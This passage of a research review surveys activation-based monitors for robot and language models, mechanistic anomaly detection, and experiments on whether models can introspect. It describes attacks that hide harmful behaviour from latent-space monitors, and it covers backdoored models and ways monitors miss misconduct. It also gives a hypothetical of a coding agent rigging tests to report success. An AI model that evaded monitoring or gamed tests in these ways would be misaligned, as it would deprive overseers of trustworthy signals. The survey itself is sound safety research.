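Robots give anomaly detectors a clearer test, because an observer can usually see whether a task succeeded. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) monitors vision-language-action models, which turn camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions into movements. It measures the Mahalanobis distance between the hidden state from which the model will compute its next action and states recorded in demonstrations or successful runs, after adding a small constant to every variance so that the covariance matrix has an inverse. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the robot can pause before acting.

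The researchers ran two models, π₀ and OpenVLA-OFT, 600 times each on simulated tasks with household objects. The monitor separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.922 for π₀ and 0.863 for OpenVLA-OFT. The best of seven existing measures reached 0.884 for π₀, based on how jerky the planned movements were, and 0.832 for OpenVLA-OFT, based on token probabilities. The monitor classified 93.4% of OpenVLA-OFT's runs correctly, but always predicting success would have been right 95.7% of the time, because the model succeeded in 574 of its 600 runs.

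Performance also depended heavily on the kind of task. In a separate test of π₀, Lyu and colleagues held some tasks out of the data used to fit the monitor. On those tasks, its AUROC was 0.965 for the object suite, but 0.581 for the suite that varied spatial arrangements, 0.599 for the one that varied goals and 0.709 for the one with ten longer tasks. The competing detectors also did poorly on the last three suites, so the problem doesn't seem specific to Mahalanobis distance.

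On a real robot arm, the AUROC was 0.912 over 240 runs of six tasks. The researchers also sent the arm towards the edge of its workspace, where its built-in protection stopped it in all 20 trials. With the monitor switched on, the software halted the arm before that point in 16 of 20 trials. These trials show that the monitor can warn early, but not how often it would interrupt a movement that was going well, because all of them would otherwise have ended in a protective stop.

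Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, chose a measurement with a plain meaning. They trained a linear probe on successful runs to predict how much of the task remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. If successful runs last μ steps on average, the anomaly score at step t is

sₜ = (probe's reading) − (1 − t/μ)

If successful runs take 100 steps on average, the expected reading at step 60 is 0.4. If the probe reads 0.7 instead, the robot is 0.3 behind schedule. An alarm goes off when the lag passes a threshold, but finishing early does not trigger it.

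Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 successful simulated runs of the model π₀.₅ and tested it on 600 more, half of them failures. Scoring each run by its highest probe score gave an AUROC of 0.909, and 0.900 on tasks left out of training. They also report how many failures each monitor had caught by various points in a run, with the threshold set so that 5% of successful runs triggered an alarm.

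| Monitor | First quarter | Half | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, without memory | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

SAFE is a classifier that reads the robot model's activations, and Robometer is a separate 4-billion-parameter model that processes the video. Both were also trained on failed runs. The progress probe was not, but its performance came fairly close to theirs, and it ran over 10,000 times faster than Robometer. It still missed more than a third of the failures.

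The progress score partly measures elapsed time. When a run has lasted twice the average, the expected reading is −1, so the score is 1 even if the probe reads 0. A robot that fails may keep trying until its time runs out, so a timer alone might also catch many failures. The baselines don't include a timer, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the activations. Lyu and colleagues shortened the recorded runs task by task in their test on held-out tasks, which should have reduced the effect of elapsed time.

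On a real robot, the probe's AUROC for distinguishing failed from successful moments ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. The published average is 0.78, although the unweighted mean of the six task scores is 0.72. Each task had only 20 test runs, so individual scores are unreliable, but 0.26 is well below chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilling a few beans is too small an event in the image to change the activations much.

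### Training on harmful examples instead

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that also scores hidden states over time, but its developers trained it on labelled examples of harmful dialogue. Three linear scores contribute to its reading at each token:

g = f − αc + βr

The first, f, predicts whether harmful text is about to begin, using training replies in which annotators had marked where the harm started. The second, c, detects signs of a safe and supportive reply, which lower the reading. The third, r, looks at how the state has moved since the prompt, and comes from comparing safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt. The monitor then smooths the readings:

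mₜ = 0.3gₜ + 0.7mₜ₋₁

If the previous readings were all zero, a single reading of 10 raises m to 3 before it decays. A steady run of 5s raises m to 1.5, 2.6 and then 3.3. With a threshold of 3.1, m stays below the threshold after the single spike but crosses it at the third token of the sustained rise.

The monitor was trained on openly harmful examples and tested on dialogues in which the harm was implicit, such as calm but dangerous advice. With Qwen3-8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.714 on the DiaSafety test set and 0.858 on the Harmful Advice test set. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate model that reads text as it appears, reached 0.683 and 0.822. The monitor slowed generation by 2.3%, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

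The developers then set the alarm's threshold so that it triggered on at most 10% of safe replies in their calibration data. On 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, the alarm went off within 64 tokens in 64% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 47% for a Gemma model. The rates for Qwen3Guard were 11% and 33%, but it ran at its default setting, which may allow fewer false alarms, so these figures don't show which is better.

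Because this monitor is trained on labelled examples, its alarms are better evidence of harm than an anomaly score is. Adding the score for safe and supportive replies raised the AUROC on Harmful Advice from 0.687 to 0.843. Forceful but sound advice can resemble dangerous advice, and the monitor needed labelled examples of both to separate them. Like any probe, it may miss kinds of harm missing from its training data.

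### An ordinary output for an unusual reason

A coding agent normally writes "All tests passed" after running the tests and reading the results. Suppose it instead writes this after altering the test program so that every test reports success. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag this message because a different internal process produced it, even though the message looks ordinary.

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers. In the Center's standard example, an AI guards a diamond, and the camera shows the diamond in place. This is usually because the diamond is there, but a thief could also have tampered with the camera. Christiano suggested finding an explanation for the AI's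 predictions in a set of trusted cases, then checking whether the same explanation covers a new prediction. Researchers cannot yet produce such explanations for large models, so experiments have mostly used statistical distances between activations.

A Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to more than the reason for an output. If the agent reads genuine test results and reports them in French for the first time, its internal reason is the usual one, so an ideal detector would not flag the report. The Mahalanobis distance would probably rise anyway.

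In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. An anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. A detector might do this partly by noticing the name, so the test needs a comparison in which the name changes but the way the model answers does not.

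Min and colleagues' backdoor tests are similar, since a refusal caused by a trigger can look like any other refusal. Their layer-by-layer results suggest that the monitor detects more than odd wording. In Gemma, single-layer AUROC averaged 0.52 in the first third of the layers and 0.96 in the last third. Unusual words should stand out in the early layers, so the later rise probably reflects the model's switch to the planted behaviour.

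An attacker may be able to hide that switch. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found attacks that kept the harmful behaviour while making the activations look normal to several kinds of monitor, including anomaly detectors. On a harder task, writing database queries, hiding the activations in this way reduced the model's performance. Like the experiments with probes for the planted 2023/2024 behaviour, these do not show whether a detector would notice misconduct that arose by itself.

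### Abnormal does not mean harmful

An anomaly score depends on what the developer put in the reference set. Min and colleagues found that calibrating on general instructions did not carry over to questions about emails or code, so they had to collect normal examples from each setting. A new topic, language or task can raise the score in the same way, so a company that launches its chatbot in Brazil may get more alarms from the first week of Portuguese conversations than from any attack.

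A harmless request can score higher than a malicious one. In one of Min and colleagues' tests, the user asked Llama-3 about a programming error. The clean prompt scored 4.24, below the threshold of 5.57. Adding an instruction to reply in a simple cipher, which would be harmless if the user had asked for it, raised the score to 16.47. With an instruction to add code that gives an attacker control of the computer instead, the prompt scored 3.65, lower than the clean prompt. Unlike the cipher request, the malicious code resembled the rest of the prompt.

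Harmful requests without a jailbreak gave a similar result. The monitor flagged only 27% of them on Llama-3, not far above its false-positive rate. LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled examples, separated the same requests from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.986, against 0.647 for the anomaly score. Llama-3's internal computations therefore differed between harmful and clean requests, but the anomaly score missed most of the difference.

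The opposite error occurs when the reference already contains misconduct. Suppose normal states have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on some measurement, and misconduct gives a value of about 5. With a clean reference, misconduct scores 5. If 1% of the reference runs contain it, the mean and standard deviation both rise and the score falls to 4.4. If 10% contain it, the score falls to 2.5, which may be below the threshold.

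About 77% of triggered inputs went undetected in the two backdoored models that Min and colleagues left out of their averages. Both models showed the planted behaviour even on clean prompts, so normal and triggered examples looked much alike. Common mistakes are also hard to detect, because a model that repeats a misconception may be working just as it usually does. When the researchers asked three models about popular misconceptions, the anomaly score separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.58.

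Several controls can show what a detector responds to.

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Harmless runs on new topics, in new languages and with new tasks | Alarms caused by novelty alone |
| A harmless sentence of the same length in place of the attack | Alarms caused by any change to the prompt |
| The same trigger in a model without the backdoor | Detection of odd wording rather than planted behaviour |
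| Known misconduct added to 1% and then 10% of the reference | How easily a contaminated reference hides misconduct |
| A timer, or a detector that reads only the text | Whether the internal state adds anything |
| Normal runs recorded some months later | A reference that has gone out of date |

Published tests include some of these controls. Min and colleagues found that longer injections got lower scores in all eight combinations of model and setting, so length probably doesn't explain the results, but inserting a harmless sentence would have been a more direct test. Pettyjohn and colleagues compared only clean prompts with attacked ones, so a detector that reacted to any inserted sentence could have done equally well.

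An operator can use an anomaly detector to choose which runs to examine more closely, then have a person or a monitor trained on labelled examples judge whether those runs are harmful. People should also inspect a random sample of the reference runs, since the detector will not flag misconduct that it has learned to treat as normal.

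## Testing whether a model can report its own internal state

Researchers have also tested whether a language model can detect a change in its own activations and mention it in its ordinary output, without a separate detector. If models could do this reliably, an operator could learn about such changes by asking the model. But models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can write a convincing account of an inner process that never took place.

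### What counts as introspection

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the model was imitating human writers.

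One proposed definition, a lenient one, counts a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. The example given of a report that qualifies involves sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token. The operator sets it for each conversation, so the model can't have learned its value in training. At a low setting, Gemini Pro 1.0 correctly reported that its temperature was low, citing the consistency of its replies. The causal link runs through text that the model has already written, which any reader could also inspect.

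Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four stricter criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | The model claims to know something it does not know |
| Grounding | If the state were different, the description would be too | The model calls itself a transformer because training taught it to |
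| Internality | The state influences the report inside the network, not through text the model has written | The model rereads its strange replies and concludes that someone has jailbroken it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in this state before it says so | An experimenter stimulates the urge to say "love", and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love" |

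The temperature report fails the internality criterion. Metacognitive representation is the hardest criterion to test, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence for it. Lindsey asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, rather than what it is thinking about. An urge to say "love" does not by itself answer the yes-or-no question, so a correct "yes" requires at least one further step.

### Concept injection

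To check a self-report, the experimenter has to know the model's internal state independently. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, arranged this by adding a known vector to the activations, as in the experiment that made Claude obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. The method is called concept injection. For the word "bread", a program records the state at one layer after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average state for the same prompt with other words. It then adds the difference to the state in an unrelated conversation:

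v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the strength of the injection. If a(bread) is (4, 1, 2) and the average is (3, 1, 0), then v is (1, 0, 2). With α = 2, the state (1, 5, 3) becomes (3, 5, 7).

The same strength α can have very different effects at different layers. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports that concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41. Some researchers therefore scale the vector to the length of the state they are changing, and strengths from different studies are not comparable.

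In the main experiment, the prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection started just before the question and continued throughout the reply. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before mentioning that concept. The order mattered because a model that mentioned the concept first could have noticed the oddity by reading its own words.

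Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and other Claude models succeeded less often. None of the released Claude models tested claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. That is a very good result, though the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lindsey's experiments require access to Claude's activations, so outside researchers have had to repeat them on open models.

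The model failed in several ways. With weak injections, it usually reported nothing unusual. With strong ones, the concept dominated its reply, and an injection of "dust" made it describe a tiny speck as if it could see it. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything but the concept still appeared in its reply, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The results also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When the researchers only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

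Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes another experiment, in which the prompts did not mention injections. The researchers put the word "bread" into Claude's reply to a question about a crooked painting, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually apologised and called it an accident. When they also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. This is good evidence for grounding, because the answer depended on Claude's earlier internal state as well as on the text. But the answer was false, since Claude had not chosen the word. A report can depend on the internal state and still mislead an investigator if someone has altered that state.

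*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model claimed to detect one in the trials without an injection (30 and 50 trials, respectively). The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% and 12.9% of the time, respectively.

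### Asking after the injection has ended

In these experiments the injection was still running while the model answered, so it could have affected the answer directly. In February 2026, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues removed that possibility in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an opening exchange with fixed wording, then switched the injection off and asked the model about it. The model could detect the injection only through the keys and values in its cache. They measured the probability the model gave to "yes" as the next word.

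At first, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the researchers added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a transformer can access its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

The logit lens suggested that the model had a signal that did not show in its answers to the plain prompt. After an injection, the provisional probability of "yes" approached 100% at around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. An operator who relied on the model's answers would have concluded that it detected nothing. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in their two models.

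The same prompt can help one model and hurt another. The explanatory document raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B to 88.6%, counting trials with and without an injection equally, but lowered that of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. The 32B model also did as well or better when the question just asked whether some concept seemed salient. But it might answer that question by mentioning whatever concept the injection had made more prominent, without detecting that its internal state had been changed.

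Changing the model can raise detection further. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B, which raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that training models to deny having thoughts also suppresses correct reports. They also trained a single vector and added it at one layer on every trial, which raised detection on 100 new concepts by about 75 percentage points without adding false positives.

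Fine-tuned models have the highest scores. According to Macar and colleagues, Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name 71.2% of concepts that were not in the training data, again with no false positives. The training also weakened the models' refusals. These results show that a model can learn to report an injection, but they are weak evidence about models without this training, because fine-tuning may create a new detector for this one task.

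### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make "yes" more likely whatever the question. Macar and colleagues report that Godet found this in Mistral-22B, where an injection raised the score for "yes" about as much on "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as on the question about injected thoughts. *Introspection via localization* (2025), a forum post, notes that introspection is hard to separate from the noise an injection causes, especially in small models.

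Lindsey tested whether injecting the same vectors made Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers "no", and found that it did not. Results on open models are mixed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the probability of "yes" barely changed on clear factual questions but rose by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that tend to confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

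Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that resembled the original more closely. At many layers, Qwen3-235B was as likely to answer "yes" when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked whether it had received one itself. Even at a layer where these two rates were far apart, it answered "yes" on 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as if it had hands, and on 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still answered "yes" more often to the original question at that layer. This model is therefore biased towards "yes", and at some layers, though not all, the bias could account for the whole effect.

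Macar and colleagues have geometric evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the model says "yes" whenever an injection pushes its state far enough along one particular direction. If that were true, the difference between two concepts' vectors, A − B, and its reverse, B − A, could not both trigger a detection, because they push the state in opposite directions. Both triggered detections for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

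The most direct reply is to ask a question that can't be answered "yes". In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed three models a list of ten labelled words. They injected a concept into the activations at one of the words, or at none, and asked the model to give that word's label or answer "none". They took the highest-scoring label as the answer before the model wrote anything, so the model could not use its own reply as a clue. A model that always picked one of the ten labels at random would be right 10% of the time. The table shows averages over six versions of the test, with digits, letters or number words as labels, each in order or shuffled.

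| Model | Correct position after an injection | False alarms, average | False alarms, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% | 3% to 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% | 3% to 87% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% | 0% to 50% |

A general push towards "yes" might make a model name a position instead of answering "none", but it would not help the model pick the right one. However, with shuffled digits, Llama named a position in 87% of trials without an injection, so its claim that something had changed was almost no evidence of an injection. It still found the right position in 36% of trials with an injection. The localisation scores also somewhat overstate this ability, because Zou and colleagues tested only concepts that had scored best in earlier trials.

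Correctly locating a change may also require less than it seems to. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo 3 32B. They asked the model which of nine sentences they had altered, and trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the model's activations. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. After pretraining and some further training on text, the model was right 89.6% of the time.

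Injections can be detected even in untrained networks with random weights. When the researchers used strong injections in three such networks, a probe reading a token after the list found the altered sentence 31.5% of the time, and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens. Attention evidently leaves traces of an injection at later positions without any training. A trained model may only have to learn to read these traces, much as it learns to read other information in its activations. A correct answer would then be a real report of an internal change, but it would not show that the model could report other internal states. The ability was also fragile, since accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6.

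### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect an injection without recognising its content. Much of their evidence comes from the models' wrong guesses, which tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words rather than words related to the injected concept. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial knowledge of the concept, their wrong guesses should tend to resemble it, such as "cake" for "bread".

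Correct names could come from the injection itself, since adding the vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" whether or not it has noticed anything. Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers stopped the injection before the reply, and Qwen named the right concept far less often. In the other, they made the model say the concept word before the question, for example "Bread" in place of "Ok". This improved naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. If naming and detecting relied on a single process, the extra clue should have helped both about equally.

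Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence that information about a concept survives after its injection stops. They injected one of nine concepts, switched the injection off, and asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list in shuffled order. Because the answer was a digit, a leftover bias toward the concept word could not produce it directly. Reading the answer with the logit lens at layer 62, they identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread".

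The overall measure is mutual information, the amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty about the concept. With nine equally likely concepts, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Under the best of 24 prompts, the answer removed 1.66 bits, leaving 1.51 bits, which is the uncertainty of a choice among about three equally likely concepts.

That rules out an injection that leaves only generic noise. But Lederman and Mahowald object that information about the concept can persist in the activations without the model recognising it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The mutual information they measured was highest under a prompt where the model could not tell at all whether anything had been injected, which is hard to explain if the model names a concept by first noticing it. An operator should therefore trust a model's claim that something is unusual more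 than its description of what that is.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense in *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check* (May 2026). One of the two is privileged access, which here means that the report must depend on something in the internal state that an observer could not work out from the input. Song and colleagues, like Li, set a stricter test, requiring the model to outperform an outsider with comparable resources.

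The other condition is second-order computation, which means the model must form a representation about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". Privileged access does not guarantee this. A model uses its hidden states to label a review as positive, but nobody calls this introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of the state exceeds a threshold. The rule might be very accurate and would pass a test for privileged access, but it would not represent the state as a state.

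They first applied the idea of privileged access to experiments in which Ji-An and colleagues derived labels for texts from a model's activations and asked the model to predict them. In one version, the texts described everyday actions, some of them unethical. A probe or a principal component defined a direction in the model's activation space, and each text got one of two labels depending on where its activations fell along that direction. Ji-An and colleagues showed the model labeled examples, asked it to label new texts, and took its success as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

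But the model might have worked out the labels from the texts. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's input word vectors, before any layer had processed them. With the same number of examples, these classifiers matched or beat the model at predicting labels based on principal components. In another control, the researchers shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so that its direction no longer matched anything meaningful in the texts. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. The original success is therefore not evidence that the model has privileged access to its activations. The model might still have access but be unable to use an arbitrary direction.

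They also examined a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for example by naming Rome as the capital of France. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its internal layers favoured one answer. Classifiers that saw only the input vectors for two of the names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted this as well as the model did, or better.

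| Model and answer | Language model | Best input-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, known fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, contradicting claim | 54% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, known fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, contradicting claim | 42% | 50% |

This comparison is less even than the one with Ji-An and colleagues' test because the classifiers could draw their training examples from a pool of 450, while the language models saw 30. The comparison shows that the names contain enough information to predict the labels, but not that the models used it.

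Concept injection passes the test for privileged access because the text is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues object that a model may be reacting to anything unusual. Lindsey compared only normal trials with injected ones, where "someone changed my activations" and "my state is odd" are always both true or both false. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

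When the only options were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often detecting injections and very rarely reporting them on normal trials. They also often classified the gaslight prompts as injected thoughts, which is understandable because the prompt had in a sense planted a thought and the models had no better option. The researchers therefore added manipulation through the text as a third answer. Llama still chose injection too often and did little better than chance, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's results with two options and failed with three.

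Singh and colleagues claim that success in the original experiment does not establish introspection. They do not conclude that these models lack it, and they could not test Claude.

Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an anomaly can itself be introspection. They argue that it meets Lindsey's criteria if the report depends on the internal change, the influence stays inside the network, and the answer is not a direct translation of the change into words. Lindsey also allows that a model might recognise only one property of a thought, such as that it is out of place. Even Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could represent its states without knowing where they came from, so a model that confuses a prompt with an injection might still be introspecting.

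The disagreement is therefore partly about how much the word "introspection" should imply. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid some of it by calling what they found "intervention reporting" and making no claim about second-order monitoring. The difference still matters in practice to an operator. A model's report that something is odd could prompt a closer look, but its report that someone has tampered with its activations is not evidence of tampering if an unusual prompt can produce the same report.

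### Evidence features and gate features

Singh and colleagues argue that accuracy alone cannot show how a model produces a report, and that researchers need to look inside the model. Macar and colleagues had begun to do this in March 2026 with Gemma 3 27B. They used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and approximate a layer's feed-forward step with a dictionary of features. They found a two-stage process.

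In layers soon after the injection, many features respond to it, each to its own range of concepts. Macar and colleagues call them evidence carriers. For "granite", they include features for geological terms and for more general things, such as interjections. In later layers, gate features promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates evidence carriers, which suppress the gates so that the model can say "yes".

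To test this, the researchers reset the leading gate features during injection trials to their values from a run without an injection. This switched the "no" signal back on, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate values from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model falsely claimed a detection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Resetting the 200 features that most promoted "yes" made no meaningful difference, which is further evidence against a general push towards answering "yes".

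This mechanism may explain why detecting a concept and naming it are partly separate abilities. The evidence carriers differ from concept to concept but act on the same gates, so a suppressed gate does not indicate which carriers suppressed it. Macar and colleagues found that naming the concept relies mostly on other, later parts of the network. When they reset the gates but started the model's reply with a claim of detection, the model still named the right concept 46.2% of the time, down from 57.7%.

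The gates come largely from later training. The base version of Gemma, trained only to predict text, claimed a detection about as often without an injection (42.3%) as with one. In the OLMo family, whose developers publish a checkpoint from each training stage, false positives dropped to almost zero after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Training a model to imitate good replies did not have this effect. Rubin and colleagues' base model could locate an altered sentence without preference training, but that task doesn't include the option of answering that nothing happened.

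### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues searched the models' own attention heads for the mechanism behind the answers on their ten-position test. They note that a transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may not exactly match the model's real computation. In September 2026 they reported two groups of heads in all three of their models. The 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affect whether the model names a position or answers "none", and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position.

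When the researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from an injected run into a clean run, the model named a position more often. Copying them from a clean run into an injected run made it answer "none" more often, and supplying the router heads with outputs from an injected run did not fully undo this. To test the router heads, the researchers injected a concept at one word and redirected these heads' attention to the token after a different word. On average, the second word became the most common answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

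Another experiment gave the gate heads outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. This is strong evidence that separate parts of the model control whether it reports a change and where it says the change is.

The researchers also asked why models locate some concepts more accurately than others. For the concepts located more accurately, the gate heads' queries aligned better with the changes in the keys they compare, by a factor of 1.20 to 1.80. The changes themselves were only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large. A large internal change can therefore go unreported if the relevant heads' queries are poorly aligned with it.

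Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head had much effect and that most of the effect came from feed-forward steps. The tasks may explain the difference, because naming a position requires moving information between tokens, which only attention can do. Zou and colleagues also selected their 32 gate heads as a group, so each one might have little effect alone. Neither study shows that the models represent their own representations. A feature that suppresses "no" when the state is unusual might be a sophisticated version of Singh and colleagues' threshold rule.

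### Reports without an injection

All of these mechanisms respond to artificial disturbances that never occur in ordinary use. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, instead studied reports about something the model had learned. They required a report to be faithful, meaning that it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded, meaning that the process it describes causes the report.

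Researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden preferences, such as how much weight Gregor Samsa gives to noise and price when he chooses a washing machine. The training data contained only choices, with no descriptions of the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights. At an early checkpoint, its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated weights correlated only 0.25 with the weights that its choices implied. By a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

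To test whether the accurate reports were grounded, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, one faithful and one unfaithful in each pair. They scored how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to making choices and to reporting preferences. The two sets of scores were more alike in the faithful models, with an average similarity of 0.34 against 0.08. In those models, both tasks relied most on layer 38, while in the unfaithful ones the choices relied most on layer 49.

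An auditor could in principle use such a comparison to judge whether a report is trustworthy even when they can't check its content. So far the comparison has separated two groups of models that the researchers built to differ, and the scores come from a narrow task in a single family of models. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a deployed model's account of its own reasons.

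## What self-reports say about what a system is doing

People often give confident explanations of their own behaviour that are wrong. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings on a table. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases infer a likely cause from general beliefs about why people do things, rather than observing their own reasoning, so onlookers often give the same explanations.

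In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues described a related effect they called choice blindness. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, sometimes mentioning details that only the rejected face had.

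Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, points out that experimenters cannot set a particular internal state in a person and then ask about it. Researchers can do this with an open language model, so they can check its self-reports more directly than a person's.

### Claude's account of its own addition

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a mismatch of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced the features the model used to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together these give 95, the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5.

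The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and add the tens. This was not the procedure the researchers had traced, but it correctly gives 95, so a reader would have no reason to doubt the explanation from the text alone. Claude probably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and learned to do addition separately, by training to predict the next token.

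The traced circuit only approximates the model, so it may leave something out. Still, the example shows why a correct answer with a sensible explanation is poor evidence that the explanation describes how the model reached the answer.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

A correct self-report is evidence of privileged access only if an outside observer would have done worse. Several groups have therefore compared a model's predictions about itself with an outside observer's predictions about the model.

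In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict properties of its own replies, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which the researchers took as evidence of privileged access. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) consider the second model a weak control because it learned from a limited number of examples and might have done worse for lack of data.

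Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models which sentences were grammatical. A model's answers agreed with its own word probabilities no better than with those of a very similar model. Geiping (2026) notes in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that a recurring concern in this research is that an outside observer could explain the same answers.

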